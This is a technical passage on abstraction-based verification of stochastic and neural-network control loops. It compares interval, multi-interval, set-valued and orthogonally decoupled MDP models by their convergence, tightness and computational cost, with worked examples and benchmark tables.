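### Whether the bounds converge

A single round of splitting can make the bounds worse, but in the running example they close in on the true probability as all cells shrink. The widest gap between the two-step bounds is 0.100 for cells of width 1, 0.064 for width 0.5 and 0.037 for width 0.25. It always occurs in the leftmost cell, and part of it reflects differences in the true probability between points of that cell.

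Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, give an explicit rate for a simpler model. They use a theorem by Soudjani and Abate about an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition probabilities come from one representative point per cell. For a requirement with a time limit of T steps, its answer differs from the true probability by at most

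T × δ × L × M.

Here δ is the largest cell diameter, and M is the length, area or volume of the set that the requirement concerns. L is a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state.

For the running example, L is 0.484 and M is 3, so the error over two steps is at most 2.9δ. With cells of width 0.25, this gives 0.73, about twenty times the interval chain's actual gap. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with this formula takes about 870 cells over two steps and 4,400 over ten. The formula proves convergence, but it is a poor guide to how fine a grid a problem needs. Because the bound grows with T, it doesn't cover requirements without a time limit, which Zhang and Soudjani point out need further assumptions about the dynamics.

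The theorem does not cover interval models, in which the adversary's freedom adds to the error. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) give a condition for these models based on the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The ambiguity diameter of a model is the largest such distance between two members of the same ambiguity set. If it goes to zero as the cells shrink, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the true probability, uniformly over all starting states. This holds for every time limit and every temporal logic formula about finite runs. A refinement loop that stops at a given gap between the bounds then always finishes.

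Intervals computed from the Gaussian formula meet this condition. If the noise-free next states of a cell spread over a width d in one dimension, an adversary can shift only about 0.4d/σ of the probability mass, and d shrinks with the cell. This holds without exact bounds on the network, because CROWN, interval arithmetic and the box rule all return enclosures whose width shrinks at least in proportion to the cell's. Looser methods also converge, but they need smaller cells for the same precision.

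Intervals computed by splitting the noise into pieces can fail the condition. For a target of width w and next states that spread over a width of sw, the best upper bound is the probability of a noise interval of width (1 + s)w, and the best lower bound is the probability of one of width (1 − s)w. The loop in the running example has s = 0.5 to the left of 0. However fine the grid is, the adversary can then multiply the probability of each small target by any factor between about 0.5 and 1.5, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. If the loop sends half of the probability mass to dangerous cells, the adversary can send three quarters there.

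Gracia and Lahijanian find no guarantee that this kind of abstraction converges. That finding concerns this way of computing intervals, not interval models in general. They show that a set-valued model built from the same enclosures does converge. It records which cells each piece of the noise can lead to, so the adversary can move that piece's probability mass only among those cells, which get closer together as the abstraction is refined. Their condition for convergence is sufficient, but they leave open whether it is necessary, so there may be convergence for some requirements without it.

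The proof also assumes that f has no jumps. A controller that picks among discrete actions violates this at every switching point. In the version of the running example that moves only left or right, the probability of staying in the region for one step is 0.964 just below x = 0.1 and 0.986 just above it. The cell that contains 0.1 therefore keeps a gap of at least 0.022 however small it gets, though the cell itself becomes negligible as it shrinks.

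Gracia and Lahijanian's guarantee allows cells of any shape, chosen adaptively, but it also assumes that the size of the largest cell shrinks to zero. A loop that splits only the cells with the highest scores may leave some cells at their original size forever. Splitting a few of the largest cells in every round, whatever their scores, restores the guarantee.

For models learned from data, a finer grid removes only part of the error. Zhang and Soudjani's bound for this case has a second term for the error in the estimated transition probabilities, which shrinks only with more data. In one of their tests on a linear system, reducing the cell size from 0.4 to 0.1 hardly narrowed the bounds of an abstraction that estimated each transition by counting samples, but clearly narrowed the bounds of one that used the exact transition probabilities.

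## Why the final bounds are loose and which models tighten them

If the transition intervals come from the Gaussian formula, splitting cells eventually closes the gap between the bounds, but it is often inefficient. The final interval can also be wide because the network bounds are loose, or because the interval model allows next-state distributions that no state of the loop produces. Splitting cells to make up for loose network bounds wastes memory, so it helps to find the cause first.

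### Distributions that no state produces

In the running example, with CROWN's lower slopes at 1 and two steps to go, the best adversary's first move from cell B is:

| Target | Probability the best adversary assigns | Next-state mean that gives this probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.683 | 0 |
| C | 0.248 | about 0.17 |
| Sink | 0.0027 | 0 |

The adversary tries to minimize the mass in both A and the sink, but the first requires a mean of 0.25 and the second a mean of 0. With a mean of 0.25 the sink receives 0.0064, and with a mean of 0 cell A receives 0.157. If the adversary had to choose one mean in CROWN's enclosure, the upper bound for two steps would drop from 0.9944 to 0.9940.

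Laurenti and Lahijanian separate the loss caused by the interval model from the other losses. Before intervals are introduced, their recursion finds the state in the cell that maximises a weighted sum of transition probabilities, where the weights are the current bounds on the failure probability. This problem can be solved exactly if the transition probabilities are all convex or all concave in the state, but solving it is infeasible in general. Letting each probability vary separately within its interval turns the problem into the linear program that the greedy step solves. The loss from the interval model is exactly the difference between the two maxima.

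For safety in the running example, this difference is small, and it is zero for the lower bound because all four numbers in the worst adversary's first move from B correspond to the same mean. The cells become safer from left to right, so moving the mean to the left raises the probability of the dangerous cells and lowers that of the safe ones. The same mean is therefore worst for every target.

This fails when the goal lies in the middle and consists of several cells. In the earlier example of a goal cut at 0, the probability of reaching each half is highest at a different mean. Such differences between targets are even more common with several state variables.

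### A fresh choice at every step

The adversary also chooses again each time the chain enters a cell, regardless of what happened before. Suppose the loop starts at x = −1.5 and its next state is again in A. That state is about −0.93 on average, and the probability of leaving the region in one step from there is 0.019. On every visit to A, the worst-case adversary instead puts the state back at −1.5, where the probability is 0.067.

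*Beyond Interval MDPs* and the other models below keep this freedom because their states are still cells. Only smaller cells reduce it, because their best and worst points are closer together.

Letting the adversary choose again at each step loosens the bounds more when an unknown part of the loop is constant, such as a sensor offset that is the same in every state. The adversary can then assume a positive offset in one cell and a negative one in the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision processes with uncertain probabilities, shows why the recursion cannot rule this out. An adversary that chooses separately in each state has the same options whether the model contains only the transition tables consistent with a constant offset or every combination of their rows. Only a stationary adversary, which must repeat its decisions, would respect the constant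 offset, and only if it were confined to the consistent tables. Adding the offset to the state as an extra variable that never changes also keeps it constant, but requires more cells.

### Finding the cause

To find the cause, tighten one ingredient at a time and watch the gap:

1. Keep the grid and cut each cell into pieces inside the bound computation only. If the final gap shrinks, the network bounds were too loose.
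2. For the cells with the widest gaps, take the values from the last round of value iteration and search the enclosure for the single mean with the lowest (or highest) weighted sum. If this is far from the greedy step's answer, the interval model is to blame. The search may stop at a local optimum, which would be unacceptable in a guarantee but does little harm in a diagnosis.
3. Halve the cells in part of the region. If neither of the first two steps helped and this one does, the cells were too large.

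The first two steps add no states to the model, so they should come before the third. The table shows the bounds the procedure gives on the probability of staying safe for ten steps from cell B in the running example.

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells, interval arithmetic | 0.038 | 0.973 |
| Three cells, CROWN with lower slopes 1 | 0.739 | 0.970 |
| Three cells, exact enclosures | 0.739 | 0.967 |
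| Six cells of width 0.5, exact enclosures | 0.874 | 0.963 |
| True probability, lowest and highest in B | 0.936 | 0.943 |

With interval arithmetic, about three quarters of the gap comes from the network bounds. A better bounding method would raise the lower bound from 0.038 to 0.739 with the same three cells, though someone who saw only the first row might refine the grid instead. After that improvement, the network bounds hardly matter, since exact enclosures leave the lower bound unchanged. Both adversaries now pick distributions that real states produce, so the interval model adds nothing to the gap either. The remaining gap of 0.228 comes from the size of the cells, and halving them reduces it to 0.089.

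The causes of looseness can overlap. In the second row, making the enclosure exact lowers the upper bound from 0.970 to about 0.967. Keeping the loose enclosure but restricting the adversary to one mean lowers it almost as far. Both changes remove the same slack, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate improvements. It is best to test each change from the same starting point and then both together.

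### Intervals on clusters of cells

If the interval model makes the bounds loose, giving the adversary less freedom can tighten them. One way is to bound the probability of landing in a cluster, a union of several cells, as well as in each cell. For the goal cut at 0, one interval on the total probability of landing in its two halves is enough.

Skovbekk and colleagues use clusters to tighten finished bounds without refining the grid. For each cell, their algorithm merges some of its successors into one temporary state, computes the transition interval to that state, and assigns it the lowest lower bound of its members. It then solves the inner step again and keeps the result if it is better. Merging helps because the lower bound on a transition probability grows with the size of the target, but it can also hurt because every member is treated as having the cluster's lowest bound. The algorithm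 therefore starts with the cells that have the highest lower bounds, since their successors tend to have high bounds too. On a linear system learned from 200 data points, it raised the lower bound of eight cells by 10 percentage points on average. Which successors to merge remains an open question.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) build the clusters into the model with a multi-interval MDP, which has an interval for each cluster and allows clusters to overlap. An ordinary IMDP is the special case in which every cluster is a single cell. An earlier two-layer model adds a second set of clusters that do not overlap.

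Once the constraints overlap, sorting the successors no longer solves the inner step. Value iteration must then solve a general linear program for every state and action in each round, and the computation for each program can grow with the cube of the number of successors.

### Set-valued models

Gracia and Lahijanian's second model, the set-valued MDP, needs no transition intervals. It starts from the noise partition that Skovbekk and colleagues use to compute those intervals. Each noise region c has a known probability P(c), and for a source cell q the model records the set of cells that the loop can reach from q when the noise lies in c. The model assigns this set probability exactly P(c), and the adversary chooses how to distribute that probability among its cells.

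They illustrate the difference with a linear system with two state variables and a grid of six cells, s₁ to s₆. The noise is uniform on [−1, 1], divided into five regions of probability 1/5 each. From s₁, the first region leads to s₁ or s₂, the second to s₂ or s₃, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to s₅ or s₆.

Every list contains at least two cells, so every lower bound in the interval model is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for s₁ and s₆, which each appear on one list, and 2/5 for the other four cells. The adversary can therefore assign probability 1/5 to s₁, 2/5 to s₂ and 2/5 to s₃. The real system cannot do this, because the fifth noise region always leads to s₅ or s₆, so their combined probability is at least 1/5.

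A two-layer model with the clusters {s₁, s₂}, {s₃, s₄} and {s₅, s₆} rules out this distribution. It still allows a distribution with probability 2/5 in s₂, 2/5 in s₃ and 1/5 in s₆, which is impossible because the fourth region always leads to s₄ or s₅. Using all five overlapping pairs as clusters rules out both distributions.

To see what this does to the final bounds, suppose the probabilities of success from the six cells are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. One round of the recursion from s₁ then gives:

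| Model | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each cell | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Two layers | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Overlapping pairs | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Set-valued | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The overlapping pairs do no better than two layers here because they still allow probabilities of 1/5 in s₁, 1/5 in s₂, 2/5 in s₃ and 1/5 in s₅. This distribution puts only 1/5 in the last three cells, but the fourth and fifth noise regions always send 2/5 there. Adding the cluster {s₄, s₅, s₆} raises the lowest value to 0.40. In general, intervals on every union of cells would match the set-valued model, but six cells already have 62 such unions, and the number roughly doubles with each added cell.

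### Why the set-valued model is never looser

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same grid and the same noise regions, every distribution in the set-valued model also belongs to the multi-interval model, whatever clusters the latter uses. The proof looks at one cluster K and one noise region c at a time:

- If all the cells on the list for c lie in K, the adversary cannot avoid K, so K receives the whole of P(c). The lower bound on K is the sum of exactly these probabilities.
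- If none of the cells on the list lies in K, K receives nothing from c. The upper bound on K is the sum over all the other regions.

Any distribution from the set-valued model thus satisfies both bounds on every cluster. The adversary has fewer options than in the other model, so each round of value iteration gives a lower bound at least as high and an upper bound at least as low. Both models start from the same values, so by induction the set-valued model's final bounds lie inside the other's.

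The model is also sound. For a real state x in q, the adversary can reproduce the true distribution by dividing P(c) among the cells on the list in the proportions in which the noise in c sends x to them. The adversary must be able to divide P(c) because noise from a single region can send even a single state to different cells.

For computing the bounds, however, dividing never helps the adversary. All of P(c) goes to the cell on the list with the lowest value, which gives the inner step

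L_{k+1}(q) = Σ P(c) × (lowest L_k among the cells on the list for c),

where the sum runs over all noise regions. The upper bound uses the highest value in place of the lowest. In the six-cell example, the lowest values on the five lists are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and one fifth of their sum is 0.40. The calculation needs neither sorting nor a linear program.

An interval model counts a noise region once for every cell it can reach, which can make the bounds uninformative. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) construct a loop that reaches the goal in one step with probability about 0.5. Every post image in this loop touches at least two cells, however fine the uniform grid is. All the lower bounds are therefore 0, and the upper bounds on the goal cells add up to at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the interval model gives [0, 1]. The set-valued model avoids this problem because it counts each region once.

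### Experiments

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) compared the four models on three kinds of benchmark, none of which contains a neural network. The gap in the table is the difference between the final bounds, averaged over all cells whose outcome is not already fixed.

| Benchmark | Model | Average gap | Minutes to build | Minutes to solve | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D unicycle, 901 cells, 145 noise regions | IMDP | 0.156 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.017 |
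| | two layers | 0.129 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.018 |
| | multi-interval | 0.099 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.045 |
| | set-valued | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.014 |
| 3-D unicycle, 27,001 cells, 101 noise regions | IMDP | 0.497 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 0.55 |
| | two layers | 0.490 | 12 | 22 | 0.56 |
| | multi-interval | none | 56 | over 360 | 1.9 |
| | set-valued | 0.260 | 3.5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 4-D temperature control, 20,737 cells, 257 noise regions | IMDP | 0.150 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
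| | two layers | 0.150 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| | multi-interval | 0.102 | 39 | 110 | 0.83 |
| | set-valued | 0.021 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 0.54 |

The set-valued model has the smallest gap in every case and is the fastest to build. The two-layer model hardly improves on the IMDP in three and four dimensions. The multi-interval model does better, but its linear programs ran past the six-hour limit on the 3-D unicycle.

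On the 2-D unicycle, the set-valued model with 2,026 cells has a gap of 0.033 and takes 1.8 minutes in total. The IMDP with 5,626 cells has a larger gap, 0.048, and takes 19 minutes. Changing the model therefore tightens the bounds in much less time here than refining the grid does.

Tighter bounds can also produce a better controller. On the 3-D unicycle, where the program chooses among ten actions, the strategy from the set-valued model succeeded in 90.9 per cent of simulated runs, against 88.0 per cent for the IMDP strategy. The corresponding lower bounds, averaged over random starting cells, were 0.707 and 0.479. In the temperature benchmark, the controller is a fixed look-up table and the task is to stay safe for 15 steps. The lower bound rose from 0.857 to 0.975, and every simulated run stayed safe.

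All the programs ran in MATLAB on a single processor thread, so an optimised implementation could change the times. In a later test on a one-dimensional temperature model, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) refined the grid eight times, to 1,280 cells. The set-valued model's gap fell below 0.02, while the IMDP's did not improve.

### When the set-valued model costs more

An interval model stores two numbers for each possible successor of a cell. A set-valued model stores a list of cells for each noise region, so a cell on ten lists is stored ten times. The number of steps in each round of value iteration grows with the total length of the lists.

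The set-valued model needs less time and memory than the IMDP when the grid is fine and there are few dimensions and noise regions. On the 2-D unicycle with 5,626 cells, it took 4.5 minutes to solve, compared with 17 for the IMDP, and used about a third of the memory. With more dimensions, each post image touches more cells and the lists overlap more. On the 3-D unicycle, the set-valued model took 3.6 times as long to solve as the IMDP and used 1.7 times as much memory. On the 4-D temperature model, it took 6.1 times as long and used 2.7 times as much memory.

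Using more noise regions tightens both models, but it increases the set-valued model's memory use and reduces the IMDP's. Going from 37 to 101 regions on the 3-D unicycle lowered the set-valued model's gap from 0.558 to 0.260 and raised its memory use from 0.49 to 0.96 GB. The IMDP's memory use fell from 0.63 to 0.55 GB because smaller post images leave each cell with fewer possible successors.

Models that store separate intervals for each coordinate, such as those in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, also rule out some impossible distributions and save memory.

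### Gaussian noise and closed-form intervals

The proof that the set-valued model is never looser applies only when the intervals are computed from the same noise regions, as they were in the experiments. For additive Gaussian noise, the box rule gives much narrower intervals, as the transition from B to B showed.

The set-valued model can therefore give looser bounds than an ordinary interval Markov chain. In the running example with exact enclosures, the interval chain bounds the one-step probability of leaving the region from B between 0.0027 and 0.0064. The set-valued model gives 0.0016 to 0.0076, even with infinitely many noise regions. Over ten steps, the bounds from B are [0.739, 0.967] for the interval chain and [0.733, 0.976] for the set-valued model. The interval chain is tighter here because the box rule fixes one mean and then averages over all the noise, whereas the set-valued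 adversary may pick a different starting point in B for each noise region.

A set-valued model is most promising when the noise is not additive, or has a shape for which no closed formula exists. For Gaussian noise, it is safest to compute both sets of bounds and, for each cell, keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. Both models are sound, so for a fixed loop the combined bounds are too.

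### What a neural loop needs

The set-valued model needs only an enclosure of the next states for each cell and each noise region. Skovbekk and colleagues note that local linear bounds on the dynamics can provide this enclosure, and CROWN computes such bounds for a neural loop.

With additive noise, each cell needs only one run of bound propagation. The program adds the noise region to the enclosure of the noise-free next states and lists the cells that the result touches. For cell B, the exact enclosure is [−0.25, 0]. If the noise lies in [0.25, 0.5], the next state lies in [0, 0.5], so the list contains only B. CROWN with lower slopes of 1 gives the enclosure [−0.25, 0.25] and next states in [0, 0.75], so the list also contains C. The adversary can then send all of this noise region's probability, 0.150, to either B or C. Loose network bounds therefore weaken a set-valued model too, and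 the first step of the diagnosis applies to it unchanged.

If the noise enters the loop in another way, for example by multiplying the control, it becomes an additional input to the function that CROWN bounds. Each run then covers one cell and one noise region. For a fixed loop on a grid the size of the 3-D unicycle's, with 101 noise regions, CROWN has to bound the function over about 2.7 million boxes instead of 27,000.

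Gaussian noise also requires one unbounded region for its tails, and noise in that region may take the loop to any cell or the sink. The worst-case adversary sends all of the region's probability to the sink. If the bounded regions extend to four standard deviations in each of two coordinates, this adds about 0.0001 per step to the upper bound on the probability of failure.

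## How cost grows with the number of state variables

Interval models and set-valued models both start from a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The computation has three parts that grow at different rates: the table of transition intervals, the network bounds and the cell vertices.

### Cells, transitions and network bounds

A grid with m slices per axis and n state variables has mⁿ cells. An ordinary IMDP stores a lower and an upper bound for every combination of source cell, action and target cell, so a full table holds 2m²ⁿ numbers per action. At 8 bytes per number, that is 16m²ⁿ bytes. With eight slices per axis, each extra variable multiplies the table by 64:

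| State variables | Cells | Full interval table | Vertices per cell | Vertices of the hull, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 66 kB | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 268 MB | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 17 GB | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.1 TB | 64 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 70.4 TB | 128 | 16,384 |

Halving the cell width on every axis multiplies the size of the transition table by 4ⁿ for n state variables, or 4,096 for six, but typically only halves the gap between the final bounds.

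The number of CROWN runs grows much more slowly than the number of transition intervals, because CROWN runs once per cell and action, however many target cells there are. The seven-dimensional grid in the table needs 2.1 million runs per action but has 4.4 trillion transition intervals. For a network of a few hundred neurons, CROWN is therefore rarely the slowest part.

A program can save memory by using a sparse table that leaves out targets the loop is very unlikely to reach. The lower bound on safety stays valid if the program adds the omitted targets' upper bounds to the sink's upper bound. This saves a lot of memory only when the region is many noise standard deviations wide.

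The last two columns matter only for methods that use the convex hull of the next-state means. Adams and colleagues find the lowest landing probability on the hull by checking its vertices, which could take 7 × 10¹⁶ evaluations over all pairs of cells on the seven-dimensional grid. The box rule needs no vertices because it computes the smallest box around the hull directly from A_L c − |A_L|δ + b_L and the matching formula for the upper bound, each of which takes about n² multiplications.

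### One set of intervals per axis

The box rule computes the probability of landing in a cell as a product of one-dimensional probabilities, one per axis. Mathiesen and colleagues use a model they call an orthogonally decoupled IMDP, which stores these factors and never multiplies them out. For each cell, action and axis, the model has one interval per slice of the axis, for the probability that the next state's coordinate on that axis lands in the slice. On the seven-dimensional grid, each cell has 7 × 8 = 56 intervals instead of 2,097,152.

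With equal numbers of slices on all axes, the decoupled model stores

2n mⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action,

which is mⁿ⁻¹/n times fewer than the full table. For seven variables and eight slices per axis, the formula gives 2 × 7 × 8⁸ = 235 million numbers, or 1.88 GB. Each axis also has a sink, which raises the total to 2.11 GB. Mathiesen and colleagues report 2.3 GB, and the tables of values and other bookkeeping can account for the rest.

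The growth is still exponential, but each extra variable now multiplies the memory by slightly more than m instead of m².

### Why the noise must be independent and the grid regular

In a decoupled model, the adversary picks one distribution per axis, and the probability of a cell is the product of its slices' probabilities. The model is sound only if the loop's true distribution over the cells is one of these products, which is guaranteed when the noise is independent across axes. The controller and the dynamics may still couple the axes in any way, because for a fixed present state they only determine the mean of the next state.

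When the noise is correlated, there may be no product distribution that matches the transition probabilities. The covariance matrix from the whitening example has a correlation of 0.71. If the mean is the origin, the next state lands in each of two opposite quadrants with probability 0.375 and in each of the other two with probability 0.125. In any product distribution, multiplying the probabilities of two opposite quadrants gives the same result for both pairs, but here the results are 0.141 and 0.016. Widening the intervals on each axis does not help. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* proves that, in general, a product-form model can be sound only if the transition probabilities factorise on the grid.

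The condition applies to the cells, not to the exact coordinates. The same paper gives an example in which two coordinates are strongly dependent because they share their fractional part, but fall into slices of width 1 independently of each other.

For Gaussian noise, whitening removes the correlation but makes the region slanted. Mathiesen and colleagues use a different method for noise that is a mixture of several Gaussians, each with independent coordinates. The mixture as a whole may be correlated, so they build one decoupled model per Gaussian and put intervals on the mixture's weights. Memory grows in proportion to the number of Gaussians.

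The grid must also be regular, which rules out splitting individual cells as Adams and colleagues did in their five-dimensional case study. The slices along an axis may still have different widths.

### Why the product set is tighter than multiplied intervals

Multiplying the intervals of the axes, as the box rule does, gives an ordinary IMDP with a larger ambiguity set than the decoupled model. An example in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) shows why.

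Suppose there are two axes with two slices each. The next state lands in slice 1 of the first axis with probability p in [0.2, 0.6], and in slice 1 of the second axis with probability q in [0.1, 0.3]. The success values in the last column are added here to show the effect on value iteration:

| Cell (first axis, second axis) | Probability | Multiplied interval | Spurious distribution | Success value |
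|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | pq | [0.02, 0.18] | 0.18 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | p(1 − q) | [0.14, 0.54] | 0.14 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (1 − p)q | [0.04, 0.24] | 0.24 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | (1 − p)(1 − q) | [0.28, 0.72] | 0.44 | 0 |

The spurious distribution fits all four multiplied intervals and sums to 1. But the first cell has probability 0.18 only when p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, which gives the second cell probability 0.42, not 0.14. An adversary can choose this distribution in the ordinary IMDP but not in the decoupled model.

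With the values in the table, the worst adversary minimises the total probability of cells (1, 2) and (2, 1). In the ordinary IMDP, it can give both cells their lower bounds, for a total of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. The lowest total over true products is 0.26, at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1.

Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the product set always lies inside the set from multiplied intervals. Like the box rule, however, the product set still uses the worst mean for each axis separately, even if the loop never produces those means together.

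### The recursive inner step

Because the adversary's choices on different axes multiply each other, one greedy step no longer solves the inner problem. Mathiesen and colleagues handle one axis at a time, starting with the last. In the example, this works as follows:

1. Suppose the first coordinate has landed in slice 1. The remaining value is 1 − q, and its minimum is 0.7, at q = 0.3.
2. Suppose it has landed in slice 2. The remaining value is q, and its minimum is 0.1, at q = 0.1.
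3. Minimise 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) over p. The minimum is 0.22, at p = 0.2.

Each line is an ordinary greedy step over the slices of one axis. The result, 0.22, lies between the 0.18 from the multiplied intervals and the exact 0.26. It is below the exact value because the adversary used q = 0.3 in the first line and q = 0.1 in the second, as if it could choose the second coordinate's distribution after seeing where the first one landed. This extra freedom can only lower the bound, so the bound remains sound. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the recursion is never looser than a greedy step on the multiplied intervals.

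For n axes, the recursion takes 1 + m + … + mⁿ⁻¹ greedy steps for each cell and action. On the seven-dimensional grid, that is about 300,000 steps, each over eight or nine slices. The decoupled model saves memory and building time, but the time for each round of value iteration still grows with the square of the number of cells.

### Benchmarks with three to seven variables

Mathiesen and colleagues compared the decoupled model with the 2022 method of Adams and colleagues on the same grids, using 12 processor cores and 200 GB of memory. All the tasks have a horizon of ten steps. The gap is the mean difference between the upper and lower bounds over the cells whose outcome is not already fixed. (The preprint prints a maximum in this definition, and the published version has the mean.)

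| Benchmark | Method | Seconds to build | Seconds to solve | Memory (MB) | Mean lower bound | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-D car learned from data, 25,600 cells | 2022 | 337 | 31 | 14,266 | 0.216 | 0.505 |
| | decoupled | 14 | 20 | 352 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| 4-D climate control, 1,225 cells | 2022 | 7.3 | 0.29 | 105 | 0.090 | 0.908 |
| | decoupled | 0.02 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 0.263 | 0.734 |
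| 4-D cart-pole network, 192,000 cells | 2022 | 42,326 | 3.8 | 1,591 | 0.000 | 0.718 |
| | decoupled | 236 | 551 | 611 | 0.004 | 0.763 |
| 6-D linear system, 262,144 cells | 2022 | out of memory | – | – | – | – |
| | decoupled | 9 | 360 | 237 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| 7-D linear system, 2,097,152 cells | 2022 | over 24 hours | – | – | – | – |
| | decoupled | 66 | 13,904 | 2,311 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

On the climate control model, the decoupled method also beats IMPaCT, whose mean lower bound is 0.174, so the product set raises the bound there by more than the boxes lower it. On a two-dimensional robot that has to reach a goal, the two methods are practically equal, at 0.889 and 0.890.

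For systems with two variables, a simpler model can use less memory than the decoupled one. SySCoRe builds an ordinary Markov decision process and bounds the abstraction error separately. On the car parking problem at 100 steps, it reaches a mean error of 0.0060 with 360,000 cells and 115 MB, while the decoupled model reaches 0.0070 with 22,500 cells and 938 MB. SySCoRe uses four times as many slices per axis, and the same ratio per axis in six dimensions would mean 4,096 times as many cells. This cannot be tested yet, because SySCoRe can only grid two-dimensional systems.

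### The cart-pole network

The cart-pole is the only benchmark in the table in which a neural network predicts the next state directly. This NNDM has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The controller is a strategy that pushes the cart left or right to keep the cart and the pole inside the region. Mathiesen and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 iterations on states sampled uniformly from the region, then used CROWN to bound it on each of the 192,000 cells for both pushes.

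Building the decoupled abstraction took 236 seconds, while the 2022 method took 42,326 seconds, or nearly 12 hours. Both methods need the same 384,000 sets of network bounds, so CROWN can account for at most 236 seconds of either run. The 2022 method spent the rest of its time on 74 billion transition intervals, compared with 34 million for the decoupled model.

The decoupled method took longer to solve the model, 551 seconds against 3.8 for the 2022 method, because its recursion works through slices on every axis, while the 2022 method stored a sparse table with only a small share of the 192,000 possible targets per row. The sparse table also explains why memory use differs only by a factor of 2.6, although a full table would have taken 1.2 TB. In total, the decoupled method was still about 54 times faster.

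The bounds are almost useless, averaging about 0.00 and 0.77 across cells. The decoupled model's lower bound is at least as high as the 2022 method's in every cell, and 0.41 higher in one, but the gap between its bounds is larger. This is possible because each method computes its upper bound for the strategy it selected, and the strategies can differ.

Comparing the cells with the noise explains much of this result. The paper prints the noise as N(0, 0.1I), which normally means a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32:

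| Coordinate | Range | Slices | Slice width | Width in standard deviations, if the variance is 0.1 | If the standard deviation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −2 to 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Cart speed | −34 to 34 | 20 | 3.4 | 11 | 34 |
| Pole angle | −0.42 to 0.42 | 24 | 0.035 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Angular speed | −34 to 34 | 20 | 3.4 | 11 | 34 |

A variance of 0.1 conflicts with the reported results. The edges of the angle range would lie at most 1.32 standard deviations from its centre, so even with a perfect controller the angle would stay in range with probability at most 0.815 for one step and 0.815¹⁰ = 0.13 for ten. The abstraction's upper bounds would also be at most 0.13, because every cell would move to the sink with probability at least 0.185. No gap could then exceed 0.13, yet the reported mean gap is 0.763.

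The linear benchmarks, which have the same printed noise, show the same conflict. With a variance of 0.1, the edges of the region [−1, 1] are 3.16 standard deviations from the centre, so each coordinate stays inside for one step with probability at most 0.9984. Over ten steps, the safety probability would be at most 0.91 in six dimensions and 0.90 in seven, but the reported mean lower bounds are 0.958 and 0.952.

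A standard deviation of 0.1 resolves both conflicts, so the experiments probably used that value. The cart-pole's speed slices are then 34 standard deviations wide, three times worse than with the printed variance.

The region is also far too large for the task. If the network imitates the standard cart-pole, in which a step lasts 0.02 seconds, a pole that turns at 10 radians per second covers 2 radians in ten steps. The allowed range is 0.84 radians wide, and a push changes the angular speed by about 0.3 radians per second per step. About 70 per cent of the angular speeds in the region are above 10 radians per second, so almost every run from there fails under any controller, and no method could raise the mean lower bound much above 0.3. The angular speed limit of 34.028235 has the same digits as the largest 32-bit floating-point number, 3.4028235 × 10³⁸, which the standard cart-pole software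 uses for unlimited speeds, so it may be a placeholder rather than a physical limit.

Dividing every axis into slices about 2.5 standard deviations wide would give about 4.7 million cells. The decoupled model would then need about 85 GB, which fits in the memory of the machine used in the experiments, and value iteration would take roughly four days at the reported speed. Limiting both speeds to between −10 and 10 would reduce this to about 410,000 cells, 2.4 GB and 40 minutes. The lower bounds for the smaller region would also hold for the original one, since leaving the smaller region counts as failure. Their usefulness would depend on how tightly CROWN bounds the network, which the paper does not report separately.

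### Linear systems with six and seven variables

The six-dimensional linear system has about as many cells as the cart-pole, but its mean lower bound is 0.958. Each slice is 0.25 wide, or 2.5 standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The dynamics multiply each coordinate by 0.7 and subtract a tenth of the next one, so the noise-free next state is never more than 0.8 from the centre on any axis. After the first step, most runs stay far from the edge. The system has no neural network and no actions, so it tests how the model's computing requirements grow with dimension under easy conditions.

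The ordinary IMDP would have been too large even as a sparse table. Within four standard deviations of the noise, the next state from a cell can land in about five of the eight slices on each axis, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells in six dimensions. Storing two bounds and an index for each of these transitions takes about 100 GB in six dimensions and about 4 TB in seven.

Going from six variables to seven increased the decoupled model's memory about tenfold and its building time about sevenfold. Value iteration took 39 times as long, nearly 4 hours instead of 6 minutes. If an eighth variable increased this time by a factor of 39 to 64, value iteration would take six to ten days, although the table would need only about 20 GB. The decoupled model is therefore limited by time, rather than by memory as the ordinary IMDP is.

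### Tighter inner steps and models built from data

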